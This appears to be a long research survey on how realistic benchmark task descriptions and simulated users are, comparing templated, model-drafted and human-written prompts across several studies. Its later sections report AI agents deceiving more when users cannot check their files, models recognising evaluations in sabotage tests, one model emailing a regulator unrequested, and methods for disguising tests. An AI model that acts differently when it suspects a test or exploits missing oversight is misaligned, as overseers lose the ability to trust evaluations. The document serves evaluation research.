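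In one outline, an agent must download an aircraft's inspection record and report whether the aircraft may return to service, but the download always fails with an error message. The template always includes this failure and a reader of the report who can't inspect the agent's files. The industry, names and document can vary as long as they are consistent with each other.

Each task has two versions that differ in a single passage. The neutral version of the aircraft task asks for a routine status report, while the other version adds, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." Across all the tasks about using tools and reporting evidence, passages like this raised the deception rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.2% to 36.8%. A model that wrote each version separately might have changed other details too, so the fixed template makes it much easier to attribute the increase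 to the added passages.

The added passage may not be a good test of temptation because it tells the agent to return a location that doesn't exist. An agent that invents one may be following an instruction as well as exploiting a lack of oversight. The template's prose is also stiff. With its slots filled, it places the agent "in a maintenance release workflow within Aviation Operations". The builders check for consistent facts, working file references and unintended differences between versions, but they don't check whether anyone would write such a request.

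### Paraphrasing sentences from a grammar

The idea of making artificial sentences natural is older than today's chatbots. In the 2010s, developers wanted to train semantic parsers, programs that turn a question into a formal query, but new applications had no questions to train them on. OVERNIGHT, a 2015 method, used a grammar (a set of rules for combining phrases) to generate formal queries with clumsy English versions. Crowdworkers then paraphrased the English, which gave developers training questions with known queries.

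In *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, Herzig and Berant (2019) investigated why parsers trained this way did badly on real questions. They used two collections of real questions, one about US geography and one about academic papers. In one example, the grammar produced "river that traverses california and that has the largest length". A crowdworker paraphrased this as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The real question was "What is the longest river in California?" The paraphrase is correct, but it keeps most of the wording and word order of the grammar's output. People who edit a model's draft similarly keep much of its style.

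The generated questions also differed in content. Negation, as in "state with no rivers", appeared in 55% of the generated geography questions but only 1% of the real ones. Herzig and Berant read 100 of the generated geography questions and judged 31 unlikely to come from a user. One of the unlikely questions about papers asked for the sum of the publication years of all papers on a topic.

The grammar also missed many forms that people use. It covered 77% of the real questions about geography and 64% of the real questions about papers. On geography, a parser trained on the paraphrases correctly answered 78.7% of the real questions whose form it had seen and 10.7% of those whose form it had not seen. Longer grammar rules would have covered 89% of the geography questions, but they generate about 250,000 sentences. Herzig and Berant paid six cents for each paraphrase, so paraphrasing all of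 these sentences would have cost about $15,000.

To separate wording from content, Herzig and Berant took the correct queries for the real questions, used the grammar to generate English for them, and asked 12 graduate students to paraphrase it in very different words. The resulting training questions differed from the real ones only in wording. The table shows the percentage of real test questions that a parser answered correctly after training on each kind of data.

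| Training data | Geography | Papers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions with their correct queries | 86.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| The same queries in graduate students' words | 77.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Real questions that crowdworkers matched to the grammar's sentences | 72.0 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| The grammar's queries in crowdworkers' words (OVERNIGHT) | 61.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 |

OVERNIGHT's average is about 34 points below full supervision, which uses real questions with their correct queries. Wording alone accounts for roughly nine points of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from what the questions ask, though crowdworkers may also have written worse paraphrases than the students.

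Herzig and Berant's alternative, in the third row of the table, leaves the real questions as they are. A program finds the five generated sentences closest in meaning to a real question, and a crowdworker picks the one that matches or rejects all five. These choices improve the program's next round of suggestions, and the process continues until it yields no new matches. Crowdworkers labelled 89% of the questions for $155, compared with $515 for the paraphrases. Each matched question gets its formal query from the generated sentence but keeps the user's wording.

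This method needs real questions, but OVERNIGHT is meant for applications that don't have any yet. The results are also about training, whereas a benchmark uses its descriptions for testing. A parser trained on artificial questions did poorly on real ones, but a model trained on ordinary text wouldn't necessarily do better on templated questions than on real ones.

### Political prompts from three sources

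Chalkidis compared real, templated and model-drafted text in a test of political leanings. He started from IssueBench, a collection of millions of prompts that ask a model for help with writing. Its builders extracted thousands of templates, such as a request to write an essay about X, from real chat logs and replaced X with a phrase naming the issue and the user's view of it. Chalkidis added requests for information and for the model's opinion. He found templates for these hard to extract because most real messages don't split neatly into a reusable sentence and a replaceable topic.

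Chalkidis's study covers immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI, the conflicts between Israel and Palestine and between Russia and Ukraine, and the conflict of the US and Israel with Iran. In the prompts on each topic, the user takes one side, takes the other or stays neutral. Chalkidis used 2,700 templated prompts and had Claude Opus 4.8 draft another 2,700. He gave the model a description of each debate, 20 real messages as examples and detailed instructions on how to express a view. It could, for instance, build a contested assumption into a prompt or cite a partisan source, but it was not to rely on loaded words alone.

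To test realism, three people and three models ranked the prompts in each of 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one prompt from each source, all with the same topic, type of request and point of view. The annotators could declare ties.

| | Real | Templated | Model-drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: share of first places | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| People: mean rank (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
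| Models: share of first places | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Models: mean rank (lower is better) | 1.71 | 2.26 | 1.56 |

People ranked the model-drafted prompts about as highly as the real ones and put the templated prompts last. But they often saw no difference between prompts, since their ranks averaged below 2, the average without ties. They also agreed with each other much less than the models did, at 0.21 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models distinguished the templated prompts more clearly than people did, which matters if evaluation awareness changes how a model answers. On requests for an opinion, the models gave 58.6% of first places to the model-drafted prompts and 25.7% to the real ones, while people preferred the real ones.

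The panel had only three people, all researchers who work on AI-related topics. Their guidelines may also have favored the model-drafted prompts, because the guidelines listed casual language and typos among the signs of a real user, and Chalkidis had told Claude to write casually, with informal grammar. He warned the annotators, though, that such signs can mislead, and invited them to follow their instincts. The panel's results are fairly good evidence that the templates read as artificial, but weaker evidence that the model-drafted prompts match what users type.

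A prompt's meaning also has to match its label. In a second test, two people and two models read 150 prompts and identified the topic, the type of request and the user's point of view. The table shows how much their answers agreed with the intended labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Readers | Real | Templated | Model-drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | People | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
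| Topic | Models | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Type of request | People | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Type of request | Models | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Point of view | People | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Point of view | Models | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The templates name the topic, so nobody missed it. Some of Claude's prompts mentioned "the war" without saying which one, even though its instructions required every prompt to make sense by itself. Prompts from all three sources caused confusion between requests for information and requests for an opinion. A question such as whether mass immigration benefits the host country could be either. Under Chalkidis's rule it asks for an opinion, but another researcher might choose a different rule.

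People had the most trouble with point of view in the templated prompts, because phrases that Chalkidis had meant to be neutral seemed to them to take a side. This is a more serious problem than stiff prose because a templated benchmark depends on exact labels, and the script can label a prompt "neutral" when readers don't see it that way.

### How a slot phrase takes a side

The phrase in the slot has to fit every template and work in one neutral and two one-sided versions. For the war in Ukraine, the phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and adding "being justified" gave the pro-Russian version. A user who sympathised with Russia would probably avoid the word "invasion". Because of the template's grammar, every user describes the events in the same words, which already favour one side.

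Chalkidis tested whether this affects a model's answers. He first corrected the vague model-drafted prompts and chose the least suggestive slot phrases, to give both methods a fair chance. He collected answers from GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Three other models rated each answer from 1 (entirely on one side) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (entirely on the other), and he used the majority rating. Subtracting 3 from the average rating gives a "lean" score between −2 and +2. For example, if 40 of 50 answers are neutral and ten receive a 2, the lean is −0.2.

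GPT-5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts were templated and 0.07 points when a model drafted them. The templated prompts produced the stronger lean in 14 of 18 combinations of topic and request. Two topics account for 85% of the difference between the methods, and the difference on the other four averages about a tenth of a point.

| Topic and request (neutral user) | Templated | Model-drafted |
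|---|---|---|
| Climate change: information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change: opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate change: writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine: information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine: opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Russia and Ukraine: writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Negative scores on climate change favour urgent action, and positive scores on the war favour Ukraine. A researcher would report that the model takes a clear side on both topics if they used only the templates, but that it is close to neutral if they used only Claude's prompts.

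The slot phrase had the clearest effect in the pro-Russian prompts. When the templates asked for information about the invasion "being justified", the answers leaned towards Ukraine by 0.96. Claude's pro-Russian requests for information produced a lean of only 0.10. The phrase can also make the model appear to agree with a user more than it does. Templated pro-Iranian requests for information, which mentioned US and Israeli strikes, moved the answers towards Iran by 1.16, compared with 0.23 for the model-drafted ones. Across all the one-sided prompts, the two methods differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction.

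Part of the gap on neutral prompts may come from Claude's instructions rather than the templates. Chalkidis defined a neutral writing request as a request for balanced text, and a neutral opinion as the view that both sides have merit. A model that answers such prompts even-handedly may just be doing what the user wants. The templates are requests for an essay on the topic, with no instruction to be balanced. Requests for information provide the fairest comparison because neutral ones only had to avoid loaded words and assumptions. For these requests, the gap is still 1.24 points on climate change and 0.73 on Ukraine.

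The study can't establish which method comes closer to what users experience, because it had too few real messages to measure the model's lean on them. If people with no strong view still write "the Russian invasion", the templated result may be more realistic. The detailed scores also come from only one small model. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern, but two models are not enough to predict how large the gap would be for others. Nobody checked the judges' ratings against people's ratings.

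### Travel requests from a model and from people

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning trips to Chinese cities, a task in which every answer is either right or wrong. It used both model-drafted and human-written requests. For the model-drafted ones, a script randomly combined an origin, a duration and other requirements, and DeepSeek-V2.5 turned each combination into a request. The instructions encouraged variety, so "Taste Beijing cuisine" might become "Try local food". The team checked the requests by hand and made sure that each had a solution.

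The human-written requests came from questionnaires. More than 250 responses yielded 154 usable requests with new kinds of requirements, such as a limit on spending in restaurants. A larger survey later supplied another 1,000. The team also wrote every request's requirements in a formal language that a program can check.

Agents that relied on a language model alone almost never produced a valid plan. The best method had DeepSeek-V3 translate the request into the formal language, then searched for a plan that met the requirements. The table shows how often this method met every requirement when it used the model's translation and when it used the correct formal version, supplied by the team.

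| Requests | Model's own translation | Correct formal version supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Easy model-drafted (300) | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| Human-written, smaller set (154) | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Human-written, larger set (1,000) | 23.3% | 31.6% |

The trips that people asked for must have been harder to plan, whatever words they used, so the middle column alone does not show that human wording is much harder to understand. If wording were the main problem, supplying the correct requirements should have narrowed the gap between the easy requests and the human-written ones, but for the smaller human-written set it grew from 15.6 to 28.6 points. Each easy request adds just one requirement to the basics, while the team selected the 154 human-written requests for requirements that the model-drafted ones lacked.

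People's language also caused problems because it left some requirements unstated. A parent who writes that the children can't eat spicy food expects the planner to avoid Sichuan restaurants without being told. In the larger set, 78.4% of the formal requirements involve a place or category that the planner has to infer like this. When Shao and colleagues removed these details from the formal version and asked models to restore them, DeepSeek-V3 got 76% right and GPT-4o got 53%.

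New combinations of requirements were an even bigger problem for the models. They reproduced the correct formal structure for 93% of familiar combinations but only 12% of unfamiliar ones, which made up 84% of the cases. Herzig and Berant found nearly the same contrast with much older technology. In both studies, the generated requests failed to prepare a system for real users mainly because they covered too few of the things people ask for.

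A later study seems to reverse the result. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ChinaTravel to test whether training on their own planning problems improved a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model fully solved 14.63% of the easy model-drafted requests, about 51% of the medium ones and 86.76% of the human-written ones. After training, it solved 29.12%, 52.78% and 93.18%.

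These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. A small open model is very unlikely to solve 87% of requests when the best specialised method had solved at most 37% of them, unless it faced an easier version of the task or a more lenient grader. The order of the new results is also strange, since medium requests contain three to five extra requirements and easy ones contain only one. Zhao and colleagues tested the model in the same way before and after training, so their results are good evidence that the training helped, but not that human-written requests are easy.

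### Is natural text always harder?

Natural text is often harder in these comparisons, but usually because the task changed along with the wording. RealSWE kept the task fixed, and a casual style alone had no significant effect. The best agent fails on TREK's requests more than half the time, even though they are stiffly worded.

Whether templated or natural wording is harder for a system probably depends on its training data. Herzig and Berant's parsers were trained on only a few thousand paraphrases, so ordinary questions differed from what they had been trained on. The average penalty for training on paraphrases fell from about 12 points with an older way of representing words to nine with one that takes account of the surrounding sentence. Current models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so a phrase like "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" may be more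 unusual for them than a typo.

ChinaTravel already contains most of what a proper test would need. Each human-written request has a formal version, which a builder could use to fill a template, so that the same trip has both a human-written and a templated description. People could also reword the randomly generated trips without seeing DeepSeek's text. Comparing the two sets of trips in templated wording would show how much of the gap comes from what people ask for.

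## Testing whether descriptions pass for real users' words

The simplest way to test whether task descriptions read like real users' requests is to ask people. Researchers also use model judges, statistics and live conversations, and these methods can give conflicting results for the same text.

| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | How natural each text seems to a reader | Patterns that appear only across many texts |
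| Model judge | How well each text fits a written definition of "user-like" | Anything outside the definition |
| Trained classifier | Whether a program can learn to tell real and simulated text apart | Whether the difference affects the benchmark's scores |
| Comparison of distributions | How often each kind of behaviour occurs in two collections | Behaviour that the chosen categories ignore |
| A person in place of the user simulator | How the tested system does with each | The difference between playing a customer and being one |

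### Ratings by people

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had five people rate the realism of each of 100 scenarios from a benchmark of honesty, safety and similar traits. The overall score was 4.10 out of 5, but that average includes ratings of how clear the user's intent is, how important the situation is, and how well the scenario tests the intended behaviour, and a textbook exercise could score well on all three. The ratings that most directly measure resemblance to real use were the lowest, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score partly to scenarios that are deliberate attacks on the model, which ordinary users seldom attempt.

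The 3.91 rating is hard to judge because the study reports no ratings of real conversations. If people gave real chats 4.0, the scenarios would be almost as natural, but a 4.8 would show a clear gap. Chalkidis's ranking of political prompts and the MAPLE comparison of search queries avoid this problem, because readers saw model-drafted text beside text from people.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also included real people in its test. Annotators read conversations between a customer-service agent and a customer, then marked the customer as a person, a bot or unsure. They judged real people to be human 80.0% of the time, the default user simulator 46.5%, and the study's improved simulator 80.4%. The rate for real people is the right target for a simulator, since annotators failed to recognise a fifth of real people as human. But the final results cover only 16 annotators and 87 conversations,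 so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between people and the improved simulator.

### Model judges and single messages

Model judges can score far more text than people can. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI assistants. They hid the user's last message in each conversation and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from the earlier messages. GPT-5 mini then scored the real and reconstructed messages separately, from 1 to 5, on brevity, informality and "information pacing", which is higher when a message gives fewer details at once.

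Across the 998 pairs that worked, real messages averaged 4.07 for user-likeness and reconstructions averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, the same in 24.9% and lower in 11.8%. The largest gap, 1.56 points, was in information pacing, so the main sign that GPT-5 had written a message was that it contained more information than the user's.

The judge measures only these three qualities, which Jeong and colleagues chose because earlier work had found simulators weak in them. A reconstruction could score 5 and still contain a request for something the user would never want. A real message can also score badly. The baker's natural request for a baking plan would lose marks for information pacing because it gives every quantity at once, even though plenty of people write that way.

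Another experiment in the study shows that a simulator can score higher while copying more of the goal's wording. Jeong and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The "role vector" is the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They added this vector to the model's activity while it wrote requests for given goals. At one layer of the network, increasing the vector's strength from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the judge's score from 1.92 to 3.39, but a measure of how much of the request repeats the goal's wording also rose, from 0.30 to 0.63. In a benchmark, the goal may come straight from the hidden specification, so a builder who relied on this judge could increase structure leakage while appearing to make the text more natural.

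Jeong and colleagues also checked the judge against 30 people, who rated 200 of the generated requests. The judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, but the correlation for informality was only 0.44. For the most strongly altered requests, people rated informality 3.32 on average, while the judge rated it 1.50. The judge seems useful for ranking versions of a text, but its tone score shouldn't be read as a measure of how casual the text sounds to people.

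### Why plausible text can still be separable in bulk

Each message in a set can be believable on its own even if no group of users would produce the whole set. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages when it played a customer, compared with 15.3% for people playing the same customers.

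Suppose a program classifies messages as coming from GPT-4o or from people, with each equally likely. If it labels a single message as GPT-4o's whenever the message is polite, it will be right (49.0 + 84.7)/2 = 67% of the time. If it has ten messages from the same source and chooses GPT-4o when at least four are polite, it will be right 88% of the time. With 20 messages and a threshold of seven, that rises to 95%. These figures assume that the messages are independent. In practice some people are always polite and others never are, so politeness alone would help less. But a program can also combine it with length, punctuation and many other features, none of which a reader would notice in a single message.

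In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to whole conversations. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which pursued it in conversation with an assistant. A model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. Another model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.

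A simple linear classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 94.7–99.6% accuracy for 23 of the simulators, when tested on conversations it had not seen in training. The exception was UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write like a user, for which accuracy was 90.9% on coding and 92.7% on writing. UserLM-8b may have had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations.

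Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They summarised the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b). On coding, Gemini rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and produced too many enthusiastic ones who said thank you.

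A simulator of bakers could fail in the same way. If every simulated baker is chatty and explains the whole day's plan, a reader may accept each one as real, because some real bakers write that way. But the collection would lack the baker who types "what do i bake tmrw" and waits for questions, so a benchmark built on it wouldn't show how a system handles such a person.

Mixing simulators that behave differently can help a little. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played a random share of the coding users, the divergence fell to 0.226. Pairing simulators that already behaved alike didn't help.

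The classifier's accuracy was measured on model-written descriptions of behaviour, not on the raw text that a tested system receives. When Mehri and colleagues compared the users' messages directly, Gemini's divergence on coding was only 0.109. They argue that the raw comparison mainly reflects the topic, which is the same in both collections. This is a good reason to use descriptions. But the descriptions may also reflect a special signal that simulators sent to end a conversation, since "direct termination" is among the phrases most typical of descriptions of simulated coding users. If the describing model was given that signal, part of the classifier's accuracy comes from the experiment's setup rather than from how simulators write.

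Even if a classifier can perfectly separate simulated users' messages from real ones, the difference it detects may not affect test results. If simulated users always ended their messages with a full stop and real users never did, a classifier could tell them apart every time, but the tested system might perform equally well with both.

Classifiers also become less informative when builders use them as targets. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a model repeatedly rewrote a program that gives the simulator extra instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message. This process favoured versions whose output a classifier rated as human and that covered a wide range of human behaviour. The classifier used 19 features, including message length and how often the customer objected. On retail tasks, the average probability it assigned of being human was 0.953 for real people,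 0.107 for the default simulator and 0.784 for the improved one. Annotators had found the improved simulator as human as real people, but the classifier could still distinguish them to some extent.

On tasks from WildChat, the improved simulator matched real people on this measure, scoring 0.990 to their 0.989. But when the researchers compared average rates of behaviour, it scored only 49.7 out of 100, while one set of real users scored 81.4 when compared with others. The simulator had become better at passing the classifier without matching people in other respects. Builders who tune their text against one classifier should therefore also use a second test that they don't tune against.

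### Replacing the simulated user with a person

In conversational benchmarks, the task description comes partly from a user simulator. Each customer-service task in τ-bench has a script. In one, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, receive any price difference on a gift card and find out how much they will get back. The simulator receives the script and writes the customer's messages. The agent sees only those messages, the company's policies and tools for using its database. At the end, a program checks the database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

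The same script can become an easier or harder task depending on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, but it may also have seen the benchmark in training.

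Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulator with 451 people in the United States, who played the customers in all 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people did each task. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the scripts.

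Simulated customers seem to make the agent's job easier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of doing a bad job, whereas GPT-4o tended to suggest another approach.

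Real users also give up. Jeong and colleagues showed models real eight-turn conversations and asked after each turn whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 correctly picked the turn at which the user left in 3.9% of conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 10.7%. Nobody measured how well people could do this. A simulated user who stays too long gives the agent chances that a real user wouldn't.

#### An index of resemblance

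Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores: communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the agent afterwards. For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum. GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48%.

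The best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. The behavioural scores compare averages, so they can miss differences in variety. If half of real customers were effusive and half were curt, a simulator whose customers were all mildly polite could still match them perfectly on these scores.

Telling a simulator how it differs from real users did not close the gap between them. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of messages with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

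#### Whether the simulator is equally accurate for everyone

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

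The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulator, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% with people in the United States. The gaps were larger at some difficulty levels and ran in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time with the simulator. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across the difficulty levels.

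Some of this error is probably due to chance. Tasks entered the hardest group because the agent had failed all five simulated runs, and it may have been unlucky on some of them. An agent that completes a task 30.8% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so new runs with the same simulator would probably have gone better too. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by chance, but it depends on just three tasks.

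The comparisons between groups of people do not have this problem, because everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a builder who checked it only against the first group would overestimate how well it predicts results for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

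#### The limits of role play

People who follow a script are still not real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations each with people and with the simulator, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of these mistakes may be typical of real users, who can be vague or misunderstand a question. But participants can also overlook a condition in a long paragraph about a purchase they never made. Someone who wants the cheapest lamp is less likely to forget that condition. The lower success rate with people may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of playing a customer.

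Filtering the conversations could distort the results in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether participants had played their parts well, and kept only the conversations that passed. A researcher judged 51 conversations by hand and accepted 40, six of which GPT-5 had rejected. If GPT-5 tends to reject confused or curt participants, the remaining ones are more cooperative than real customers, and the true gap is larger than the one in the study.

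The script can also influence people's wording, as a model's draft influences its editors. Participants in both studies could see the whole script while they typed, so they could copy its phrases or reveal facts in the same order. For its live study of 36 people and 239 conversations, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tried to prevent this with a chat interface that has three main features:

- Flashcards beside the chat suggest what the customer might do next, and a model updates them as the conversation develops. Participants can ignore them.
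- The facts of the case appear gradually instead of all at the start.
- A running summary shows what the participant has already told the agent.

Participants choose their own words but still pursue the benchmark's goal. This is a good compromise for comparing agents, the study's aim. An agent trained partly on conversations with the improved simulator completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on the default simulator. But the design is less suitable for measuring how people naturally share information, because the interface controls when participants learn each fact. Users in recorded sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, aren't playing a role, but these sessions don't give two systems the same request.

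### Whether the tested model recognises a test

A description could convince every human reader that a real user wrote it and still look like a test to the model that receives it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that assesses advanced AI, studied this while testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate possible clues in the task itself from those in the environment, which includes the user's messages and tool output.

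To isolate the effect of the environment, they needed real and simulated versions of the same kinds of tasks. They collected real sessions in which the institute's staff had used the coding agent Claude Code, and had a model summarise each as a task. Another model then played the user and the tools while an agent did the task in a simulated version of Claude Code. Three Claude models read pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and picked the one more likely to be a test.

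The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most did worse than chance, picking the real session more often than the simulated one. But all three models recognised the simulated transcript as the test more often when it showed a sabotage scenario instead of an everyday task. They often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

Better wording won't remove this second kind of clue. If nobody normally asks a model to help make other models less inclined to preserve themselves, even a naturally worded request to do so may seem like a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this would not matter if models received the same tasks in real use, because they would then be as suspicious there as in tests.

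### Refining messages with the tested model's help

A model that can recognise a test can also help its builders disguise one. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, worked with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools. Their method adds several steps before each of the auditor's messages or tool results reaches the tested model:

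1. The auditor drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each version and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the version, and a copy of the tested model picks whichever of the old and new versions seems more real. This happens twice for each of the four drafts.
4. The four winners compete in pairs until one remains, and the auditor uses it.

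Ahlqvist and colleagues paired each test transcript with a real WildChat conversation and asked the tested model which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the test transcript. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
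| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method helped with every model, but all of them still usually recognised the test. These results look much worse than the UK institute's, but the two studies made different comparisons. Souly and colleagues compared everyday tasks with other everyday tasks, whereas Ahlqvist and colleagues compared tests of misconduct with ordinary chats, which a model could often tell apart by subject alone. The tested model also served as critic, selector and final judge, so the gains may partly reflect its own criteria for realism. No person checked whether the refined messages seemed more natural.

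A naturally worded request can still look artificial if everything around it does. For coding tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the tested model inside software that real developers use, such as Claude Code. This changed the model's standing instructions and tool definitions but not the user's wording, and raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%. Adding refinement raised the rate further.

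Refinement made the conversations drift away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, most of all when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Only about 9% of its criticisms took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic, the conversations stayed closer to their purpose. A critic that judges only realism may remove a detail that the test depends on, so anyone who rewrites task descriptions needs a separate check that the required facts are still there.

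### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can pick the test out of a pair when asked may not consider the possibility of a test while it works. Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned that possibility without prompting. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These figures don't measure how often models changed their behaviour, since models often raised the possibility, did the task anyway and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't read its full reasoning.

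Ahlqvist and colleagues found more concerning behaviour in the refined tests than in the ordinary ones for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less for GPT-5.5. Refinement also changed the situations the models faced, so these results don't by themselves show that the first three behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to ignore it and had no one else to turn to. The refined tests no longer created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with similar ones hidden in routine work, a difference that may have had nothing to do with whether it suspected a test.

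To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change whether the model classifies the request as a test without changing the task. They could add a line to the baker's natural request saying that the message comes from either a benchmark or a bakery's app. If the added line changes the model's classification but not how often it solves the problem, recognising a test has no effect on this task. They could then compare the natural request with the templated one. If the model calls the template a test 90% of the time and the natural request a test 40% of the time, but solves 70% of problems in either wording, there is no sign that recognising the template changes its score.

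A model has little reason to plan the baker's day differently in a test. It has more reason to change its behavior in tests of deception or sabotage, where it may expect a bad result to have consequences, so the experiment would be most useful for those tests.
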